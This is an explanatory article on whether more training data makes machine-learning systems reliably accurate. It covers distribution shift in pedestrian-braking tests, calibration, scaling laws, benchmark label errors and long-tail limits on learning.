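# Whether more training data makes machine learning reliably accurate, and why it stays uncertain in unfamiliar conditions

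## What do accuracy, reliability and uncertainty mean for a learned system?

In machine learning, developers supply examples of a task and an algorithm adjusts a computer program until its outputs match them. Most current systems for recognising images, translating text and answering questions are made this way. These systems usually make fewer errors when developers train them on more examples, but they still make some, and they often do worse in conditions that the examples did not cover. How far additional data can solve either problem depends a good deal on what "accurate", "reliable" and "uncertain" mean.

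### Training and testing

One example of a learned system is a camera system that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake for them. Its developers start with a training set of street images on which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. The model is a mathematical function that turns an image into a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's boxes with the human-drawn ones and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the mismatch. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

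A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because a model with enough parameters can fit the peculiarities of the training images. Developers therefore set aside some labelled images, called the test set, and count the model's errors on them after training. For pedestrian detectors, they usually report the miss rate, which is the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to find. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted a pedestrian as found when the overlap between the detector's box and the human-drawn box was more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. The miss rate doesn't include false alarms, such as mistaking a poster for a pedestrian, so developers need to count those separately.

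A test score is an estimate of a model's true accuracy. It is a good estimate if the test cases and the cases met in use are independent draws from the same distribution, meaning a fixed mix of cases with fixed frequencies. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". Under this assumption, a model with true accuracy p, tested on n cases, gets a score with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true accuracy of 99% and 10,000 test cases, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the score will land between 98.8% and 99.2% about 19 times in 20. The mix that the training examples came from is called the training distribution. Developers often split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so both sets come from the same mix.

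The formula assumes that cases are independent and come from the same mix. Ten thousand consecutive video frames from one drive through one town amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent cases, so the true margin of error is much wider than the calculated one. The formula gives no margin for cases from a different mix, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran into this limit with its own ratings of automatic emergency braking. The Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. When researchers put reflective strips on the limbs of a dummy dressed in black, the CR-V did not slow for it under any of three levels of street lighting, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).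 A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its trials, so the task was possible for a production car. The institute could not say why the Honda failed. Its earlier rating did not cover reflective strips, because no dummy in the standard test had worn any.

### Three meanings of "reliably accurate"

"Reliably accurate" can mean a low average error, a low error on every kind of case, or the same right answer every time. A system can have any one of these and lack another.

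An ordinary test score measures the average. Each kind of case counts in proportion to its frequency, so a rare kind hardly moves the result, as an invented test of 10,000 cases shows:

| Kind of case | Cases | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 9,850 | 99.5% |
| Rare (1 in 100) | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

This system does no better than a coin flip on the rare cases. Fixing all of those failures would raise its average accuracy by half a percentage point, to 99.5%. Fixing every failure on the common cases would raise it by the same amount, so a developer who sees only the average can't tell which failures were fixed.

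Real detectors show the same pattern in milder form. Faster RCNN, a widely used detector, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children in tests by Li and colleagues. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians the researchers had labelled by age were children, so the overall miss rate works out at just under 6%, close to the adult figure. All eight detectors in the study missed children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already suggested several reasons: children appear in fewer street images, they are smaller, and they run, play and bend down more. More images of children might help with the first and last of these, but smaller pedestrians would still cover fewer pixels.

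Those detectors are now old, but newer ones also perform unevenly. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including three variants of the more recent YOLOv12, and found biases against pedestrians seen from the side and against those with parallel legs or straight elbows. Few developers would have thought to list "straight elbows" as a kind of case. This is a general difficulty with the second meaning, because nobody has a complete list of kinds. A test can establish at most that error is low on every kind that somebody checked.

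The hidden kind can also matter most. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that there was no difference on unlit roads at night. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Manufacturers have since improved night performance. In night tests at 25 mph, cars from 2019 avoided none of the impacts, while four models from 2024 and 2025 avoided 60%, according to the American Automobile Association's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). The newer cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy in high-visibility clothing by day, but at night the effects of the same clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Darkness and bright clothing are both common, but the combination caused problems, and the number of possible combinations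 of conditions grows much faster than anyone can test them.

A German test from October 2026 isolates the effect of clothing better. For each of six current cars and each scenario, the automobile club ADAC first found the highest speed at which the car still avoided a dummy in dark clothes at night. It then changed the clothes and tested the car at the same speed, as ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) describes. Every car therefore avoided the dummy in dark clothes by design, and differences between the cars mean little because each had its own speed. The test instead shows how changing the clothes affected each car, and nearly every one failed with a child dummy in reflective clothing and a school satchel. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the cameras or sensors, according to dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. Neither the law nor the standard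 Euro NCAP protocol requires a test with such clothing.

The third meaning, the same right answer every time, matters less for a detector, which usually produces the same boxes when it processes the same image twice. It matters a great deal for language models, which write text by repeatedly drawing a next word from a list of likely ones, and for the agents that developers build from them to carry out tasks with software tools. Pass@1 is the rate of success on one try, and pass^k is the rate of success on all of k tries. Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 90%. The first always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten, so its pass^5 is also 90%. The second has a 90% chance of solving any task on each try, so its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. People who use the first agent can learn which ten tasks to do themselves, but users of the second can't predict which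 tasks it will fail.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 14 language models on two sets of agent tasks five times each, with deliberate randomness switched off wherever the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. An agent that fails the same task all five times gets full marks on their consistency measure, so the third meaning has to specify the same *right* answer.

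The newest of those models dates from late 2025, and later ones can do better. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports three runs of 25 engineering problems. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in every run, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 in all three. The margins of error on their first-run scores overlapped, so a single run would have left the gap in doubt. Astra's 75 successes are still a short record, because a model that failed 4% of its tries at random would succeed 75 times in a row about one time in twenty.

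### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* (dice), comes from noise or missing information in the input. At dusk, a distant pedestrian and a distant signpost can both produce the same smudge of a few grey pixels. If 70% of such smudges are people, the best possible predictor will answer "person" and be wrong 30% of the time. More examples of the same kind cannot remove this uncertainty, but, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, measuring something else about each case can. For example, a heat-sensing camera might well distinguish the person from the signpost.

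Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable data could remove it. For example, a detector trained only on daytime images has no data on how people look in headlights. Its output for a night image may be close to arbitrary, even when the image shows a pedestrian clearly.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat the division as a modelling convention that changes with the type of model and its input features.

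There is a harder problem in the standard definition, which describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Which data? Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, answers with a small construction. A fair coin sets a hidden value J to 0 or 1. Inputs come from two places, which one may think of as day and night. In the day, labels are coin flips that have nothing to do with J. At night, the label equals J. Every training example comes from the day, and the task is to predict a label at night. The usual measure splits the total uncertainty like this:

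H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Here Y is the answer and D is the training data. H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and I is mutual information, the amount by which learning J would reduce the uncertainty about Y. The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. In Young's example the total is one bit. Knowing J would remove all the uncertainty, so the aleatoric term is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. A million more daytime examples would not reduce it, but a single night-time example would remove it.

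The example is extreme, since real daytime images carry some information about how people look at night. Young also considers a noisy version in which a small fraction η of the training examples come from the night. More data then reduces the uncertainty, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η. The distinction between more data and different data still applies outside this toy case, and the familiar phrase "reducible with more data" does not separate the two.

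### Calibration

A pedestrian detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and other software decides from that score whether to brake. The score is useful only if it means something. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: among all answers given at 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, ignoring its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers. An invented example with 400 answers:

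| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |

The system is clearly overconfident in the top row. The ECE is (100/400) × 15 + (100/400) × 5 + (200/400) × 0 = 5 percentage points.

Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. A model that is right 99% of the time but always reports 70% confidence is very accurate and badly calibrated, with an ECE of 29 points. If half the images in a test set contain a pedestrian, a program that guesses at random whether each one does and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. Its confidence score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

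Improving one of these properties does not necessarily improve the others. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the neural networks of its day had become less well calibrated even as their classification errors fell. But in a 2021 comparison cited by *VOLTA* (2026), two newer designs, the MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, were highly accurate and well calibrated. Among the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but mostly got worse on general assistant tasks.

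Calibration is also an average, so it can hide poor results for a particular group. Suppose a detector reports 100 pedestrians, each with 90% confidence. Ninety of the reports are of adults, and 87 of those are correct. The other ten are of children, and three of those are correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated overall, since 90 of the 100 reports are correct, but its reports of children are correct only 30% of the time. Like an accuracy score, good calibration on a test set does not carry over to a different mix of cases.

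That leaves two questions. Does more training data make a system reliable on familiar cases, including rare ones, and across repeated tries? And how do its accuracy and the usefulness of its confidence scores change on cases unlike any in its training set?

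## Does error fall to zero as training data grows?

More training data usually lowers a system's error on familiar cases, meaning cases from its training distribution. Whether the error can reach zero depends on the task. Mathematicians have proved that it can for tasks without noise, and for some of these tasks they can also state how many examples are enough. On real tasks, researchers usually find that error levels off above zero. More data would remove some of the remaining error, but some is inherent in the task, and a surprisingly large share comes from mistakes in the answer key.

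### A guarantee for a finite list of rules

The simplest guarantee limits the probability that an algorithm will pick a bad rule from a finite list of candidates, one of which is perfect. The algorithm receives n labelled examples, discards every rule that gets any of them wrong, and picks any rule that is left.

Call a rule bad if its true error rate is above ε. Each example then has a chance of more than ε of exposing it, so the rule survives all n examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the list has |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H| times as large. Requiring this product to be no more than δ, the risk of failure that the developer will accept, and solving for n gives:

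n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million rules and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 13.8 + 4.6 = 18.4, so about 1,842 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes a hundred times as many examples, about 184,200. The length of the list matters much less. With a trillion rules instead of a million, the 1% limit takes about 3,224 examples.

This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The training examples and all future cases must be independent draws from the same distribution, and every label must be correct. The developer must fix the list before seeing the data, and the list must contain a perfect rule. The algorithm must also be able to find a rule that fits every example, which can take impractically long even when one exists.

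The formula is also very pessimistic for modern neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16 billion) different rules, so the formula gives about 1.1 trillion examples for an error rate of 1%. Networks often reach that error rate with far fewer examples.

### Three possible learning curves

Bounds of this kind are pessimistic partly because they hold for every possible data distribution, including the worst. A developer usually has one distribution and keeps collecting examples from it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) analysed that situation for yes-or-no tasks without noise in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, the best achievable learning curve must fall exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly, depending on the set of candidate rules.

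A finite list of rules gives the exponential curve. Suppose every imperfect rule on the million-rule list is wrong at least 1% of the time. After 1,842 examples, the chance that any imperfect rule has matched them all is below 1%. After twice as many, it is below one in ten billion. If no imperfect rule has matched every example, the rule the algorithm chooses has no error.

Error falls more slowly when the possible rules include wrong ones with error rates arbitrarily close to zero. For example, the task may be to find the temperature above which a machine fails. A wrong threshold can be arbitrarily close to the true one, and n examples show only that the true threshold lies between the highest temperature at which a machine worked and the lowest at which one failed. The gap between those temperatures shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and so does the error.

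If the candidates include practically every possible rule, some algorithm's error still tends to zero on every noise-free distribution, but no rate of decrease is guaranteed. For any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the error repeatedly exceeds that rate as the data grow. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three-way result from yes-or-no questions to questions with any fixed number of possible answers, again without noise.

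Under these assumptions, error can always fall to zero as training data grows without limit. That is little help to a developer deciding how much data to buy, so researchers measure how error changes with the amount of data.

### What researchers measure

Hestness and colleagues in 2017, Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 all found smooth, predictable curves. As Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov recount in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the test loss fell as a power of the amount of data, the size of the model and the amount of computation, over many orders of magnitude. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. The best known is the Chinchilla law, after the language model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained:

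L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss on text it has not seen, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that A/N^α is the loss added when the model is too small, B/D^β is the loss added when there is too little data, and E is the loss that remains when both of those terms fall to zero. Adding training data reduces only B/D^β.

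The exponent β determines how expensive that is. To halve the data term, a developer must multiply the data by 2^(1/β), and to cut it tenfold, by 10^(1/β). The Chinchilla fit put β near 0.28, so halving takes about 12 times the data and a tenfold cut about 3,700 times. Other values of β give very different costs:

| Data exponent β | Data needed to halve the term | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
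|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the finite-list guarantee) | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times |
| 0.235 | 19 times | 18,000 times |

Estimates of β for language do vary this much. Barkeshli and colleagues got about 0.5 with small two-layer networks, while Kim, Kotha and colleagues got 0.23 to 0.24 in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*. The two teams used different text, models and fitting methods, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that researchers who leave the floor, E, out of the fit can easily underestimate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

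Many theorists attribute the power-law fall in error to power laws in the data. In text, for example, a few words are very common and most are rare. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks to predict random walks on a randomly wired graph, which has no such structure. The loss still fell as a power law, with a data exponent of about 0.75. A program that counted how often each step followed another would have an exponent of 1, so the networks learned this task more slowly than the program would. In every experiment they ran, a power law fitted the effect of data far better than an exponential curve, and the exponential rates that Bousquet and colleagues proved possible did not appear.

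### When data runs short

There may not be twelve times as much data to train on. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the stock of web text grows by about 3%, while the computation used for training grows fourfold. Developers therefore train on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla law does not cover this case because it assumes that every token is new.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes through the same text and added a penalty for repetition. In its simplest form, with U unique tokens and R extra passes, their law is:

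L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

In this law, repeated text shrinks the data term just as new text would, but each extra pass adds a penalty that is larger for big models and small datasets. The penalty represents overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and predicts new text less well as a result. In a more detailed version of the law, each further pass does more harm than the one before. The researchers tested that version by training the models it implied. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed budget of computation, the Chinchilla law gave a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, while the more detailed law gave one of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely next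 tokens the model is in effect guessing between.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) corrects another problem with the Chinchilla law, which predicts that loss goes to infinity as the data shrink. A real model can hardly do worse than one that has learned nothing, so Bryant and Liu's formula levels off at that loss. It also counts unique examples separately from the total number seen, so it can distinguish between models that are too small, need more training, or have overfitted. When they fitted several formulas to smaller runs and used them to predict larger ones, theirs had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. The formula implies that any fixed dataset has a best model size, beyond which the loss rises even with unlimited computation.

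With only 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues kept lowering the loss by making the model larger. To do so they had to retune the training for each size. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The apparent conflict with Bryant and Liu arises because they fitted their formula to one training recipe at a time. Overfitting on scarce data therefore depends partly on how developers train the model, and they can reduce it.

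Kim and colleagues went further by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination, even with unlimited computation. This gain seems to come only once. All their recipes had nearly the same data exponent and floor, so each further halving of the data term would still require multiplying the data by about the same factor. They fitted these curves to four dataset sizes, the largest with 1.6 billion tokens, and expect the fits to be noisy. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026), on sorting the sprays of particles that come out of collisions, reports the same pattern in particle physics, where repeating data changed the coefficient B but barely changed the exponent.

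Changing the quality of the training text can improve or worsen the exponent. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 datasets from one web crawl by filtering, removing duplicates and having a language model rewrite pages, then trained more than 2,000 models on them. Both coefficients and exponents changed, often in conflicting directions. One exponent improved when they removed offensive pages, got worse when they removed garbled text, and improved again when they removed duplicates. A dataset that was best for small models could do worse than others for large ones, so a trial run on small models may pick the wrong data. They also cite a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues that suggests a possible way around the power law, in which error fell at a nearly exponential rate when the examples to keep were chosen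 adaptively during training.

### Why the floor is not zero

None of these methods removes E. For a system that sorts inputs into categories, the lowest achievable error rate is that of the best possible predictor, called the irreducible error. It comes from noise and missing information in the input. For example, even the best possible predictor gets 30% of the grey smudges at dusk wrong. People may also disagree about the right answer, in which case the measured error depends on whose label the test uses.

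The effect of wrong labels in the training data depends on whether they follow a pattern. If annotators mislabel 10% of images at random, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image, and a model with enough data can learn the right rule. It would still appear to be wrong about 10% of the time on a test set mislabeled in the same way. But if annotators always mistake one species of snake for another, more of their labels will only teach the model the same mistake.

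For language models, E instead measures how unpredictable text is. Kim and colleagues estimated floors of 1.89 to 1.96, which correspond to a perplexity of about seven. Even a perfect predictor of that text would be about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among seven equally likely ones. Most of that uncertainty has nothing to do with truth. After "She opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or "window", and none of them is an error. The answer to 17 × 23 is always 391, so it adds almost nothing to E. A model whose loss is exactly at the floor could therefore get every multiplication right.

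A model can also have the lowest possible loss and still give wrong answers. If 5% of the pages that answer a question get it wrong, a perfect predictor of those pages will give the wrong answer a 5% chance, and a system that samples from its predictions will be wrong about 5% of the time. Lower loss tends to go with better answers. For example, Kim and colleagues' best ensemble beat their best standard model by an average of 9% on three sets of test questions. But there is no general formula for converting a loss into a rate of wrong answers.

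### Errors in the answer key

Measured error can also stay above zero because some of the test's labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that seemed implausible given a trained model's predictions, and five people then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). It was about 6% for ImageNet, the standard image recognition test with 1,000 categories.

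These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the earlier figure. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet category. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to non-experts.

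*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of another dataset, explains how a program can miss so many wrong labels. Seven annotators spent about two years reviewing the dataset, a collection of scanned pages sorted by document type. They found a wrong label, or one they could not decide on, for 11.8% of the test pages. Automatic checking estimated 2% to 6%, and caught fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels. The program looks for labels to which a model gives a low probability, but the model learned from those same labels. If the original labels repeat a mistake consistently, the model gives the wrong label a high probability, so the program misses it.

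Northcutt and colleagues had already seen a related effect. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the correct ones less often. A developer relying on the original score would have mistaken this for progress. Volkov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Scoring with the new labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet's labels, but by 5 to 6% for general-purpose models that process both text and images. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any of several objects in an image now counts as correct, but that applied to both groups.

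As models improve, bad labels make up a larger share of the remaining errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the ImageNet images that 66 image classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Some test sets have far fewer wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a majority vote among people contradicted the label for just 0.8% of images.

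Even careful people disagree about the right label. Guo compared Volkov and colleagues' new labels with those from an earlier relabelling project, and the two agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right. When people disagree this often, 100% accuracy has no clear meaning.

Tests for language models, including the hardest ones, have similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, could confirm only 668 as correct as released. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle them. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces how such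 errors spread when newer tests copy flawed questions from older ones.

Programming tests run a model's code against a set of checks instead of comparing it with an answer key, but the checks can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, the checks or the problem description had serious faults. Some checks required a function name that the description never mentioned. That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test, so a score much above 84% would have been very hard to reach without having seen the solutions. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and there were signs that it had seen the solutions in its training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later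 withdrew that recommendation after finding about 30% of that test's tasks faulty, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Bad labels in the tests explain only some of the errors that models appear to make. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned questions from fifteen popular tests and found that the leading models of early 2025 still failed some simple ones, including word problems for primary-school children. Bad labels had hidden those failures, because a developer who expects 5% of the answer key to be wrong has little reason to investigate a score of 95%.

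### The reliability ceiling

With a perfect answer key, the limit depends on how far the input determines the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns this into a number between 0 and 1, which he calls the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

X is the input, such as a user's request, and Y is the right answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. A model's output depends only on the input and on random choices unrelated to the right answer. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that this output can't carry more information about the right answer than the input does, whatever the model's design or size.

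R* is the share of uncertainty about the answer that the input removes, not an accuracy. For example, if both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally common and the input always leaves a 10% chance that the likelier answer is wrong, the best possible accuracy is 90%. But H(Y) is one bit and the input leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so R* is only 0.53.

Majumdar splits the shortfall in two:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

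The term δᵣ stands for missing context that someone could supply. If a user asks for a program that sorts a customer list without saying whether to sort by name or date, the model can only guess, but asking the user would settle it. Giving the model documents, examples or access to a database can close only this part of the gap. The term δᵤ stands for ambiguity that no context would settle, as with a request for a moving poem.

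He counts missing knowledge of the world in factual questions as missing context, but this example fits the definition badly. The question "What is the capital of France?" fully determines its answer, so its ceiling is 1. If a model gets it wrong, it lacks knowledge that training data could have supplied. R* describes only the task, and a model can be far below it for reasons that more data would fix.

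The formula's ceiling is 1 when the input fully determines what counts as correct. Majumdar lists arithmetic, formal proofs and programs with complete specifications as examples. Many different programs can meet the same specification, but that doesn't lower the ceiling as long as any of them counts as correct. For these tasks, nothing in information theory prevents a model from being right every time. The high floor of the Chinchilla law doesn't prevent it either, because that floor reflects the many ways of wording a text. But a ceiling of 1 doesn't determine how much data a model would need to reach it.

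Each step of an output is another chance to go wrong, so long outputs might seem to bring the limit back. One version of Majumdar's theorem about this is faulty. In the working paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), he assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, and concludes that an output of L steps fails with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−εL). That does not follow, because a model that never makes an error meets the assumption and never fails.

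*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* correctly treats a minimum error rate per step as an assumption. If each of L steps has at least a probability ε of going wrong, and later steps cannot repair the damage, then the whole output is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL). With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that limit is about 37%. The result depends on both conditions, but a programmer's tests or a proof checker can catch an error in time to correct it, and there is no theorem that ε must stay above zero on a fully specified task.

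## Why do rare cases need so much data?

Even on a fully specified task, a model may give a wrong answer because the relevant fact appeared only once in its training data, or not at all. This happens often because most kinds of case are rare. A few birds, surnames and software packages are very common, and a great many others hardly ever appear. These rare kinds form the long tail of a distribution, and together they are common even though each makes up a tiny share of the cases.

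Collecting data at random is a slow way to find rare cases. If a type of case makes up one in a million, a developer needs about three million random examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Nearly all of those examples will be of types that the dataset already covers well.

### Estimating what the data has missed

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of examples. It doesn't require knowing what the missing kinds are. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, and it goes back to Alan Turing.

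Suppose a wildlife camera has taken 20 photographs: eight of deer, five of foxes, three of badgers, and one each of an otter, a marten, a lynx and an owl. Four species appear only once, so the chance that the next photograph shows a new species is about 4/20, or 20%. This is because if you pick one of the 20 photographs at random, there is a 4/20 chance that its species doesn't appear in the other 19. The next photograph is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 20 photographs instead of 19.

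With so few photographs, the estimate is rough. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites proofs that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n independent examples, whatever the distribution.

As data grows, the chance that the next example is of a new kind falls at a rate that depends on how frequency is spread among the rare kinds. The table compares two invented distributions. In one, 1,000 kinds are equally common. In the other, a million kinds have frequencies proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the first. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, roughly describes how often different words occur in a text.

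| Examples collected | Chance of a new kind, 1,000 equal kinds | Chance of a new kind, a million kinds under Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 47% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 15% |

Under Zipf's law, the kinds ranked 1,001 to 10,000 make up about 16% of all cases, and so do those ranked 10,001 to 100,000. Ten times as much data covers roughly one more of these ranges, so each tenfold increase lowers the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind by about 16 percentage points. That chance approaches zero only once the examples far outnumber the kinds.

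### Learning from a single example

A long-tailed dataset contains many kinds of example that appear only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model must memorise the labels of these examples to come close to the best achievable accuracy. By his definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it gives that label when the example is in the training set, but probably would not if the example were left out.

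His argument concerns examples that are the only one from their group in the dataset. Some come from groups that make up about one case in n, where n is the size of the dataset. More cases from such a group will probably appear when the model is used, so fitting the example improves accuracy. Others come from groups so rare that another case will practically never appear, so fitting them doesn't help. No algorithm can tell the two kinds apart from one example, so it has to fit both. That includes some mislabelled examples, if the given label is still the most likely one.

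Feldman considered 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples would be the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. This assumes that the label of a rare kind cannot be inferred from the other kinds. Where it can, the increase in error is smaller.

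The experiments he cites agree with the theory but do not isolate the effect of memorisation. Differentially private training limits the influence of any one example, and so prevents memorisation. In a 2017 study, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. But private training also disturbs learning in other ways, which may account for some of the drop. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. Memorised examples may also be useful beyond their own group. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine them to handle new mixtures of rare features.

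### A lower limit on errors about arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala applied the Good–Turing estimate to language models. They were interested in hallucinations, the field's term for plausible but false statements, and in base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can supply. In outline, it is:

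hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Calibration here means that the statements a model generates with a given probability have an average frequency in real text equal to that probability.

Suppose a tenth of the facts in new documents are absent from the training data. A calibrated model must then give about a tenth of its probability to statements it has not seen. The data doesn't show which of those statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that tenth goes to false statements.

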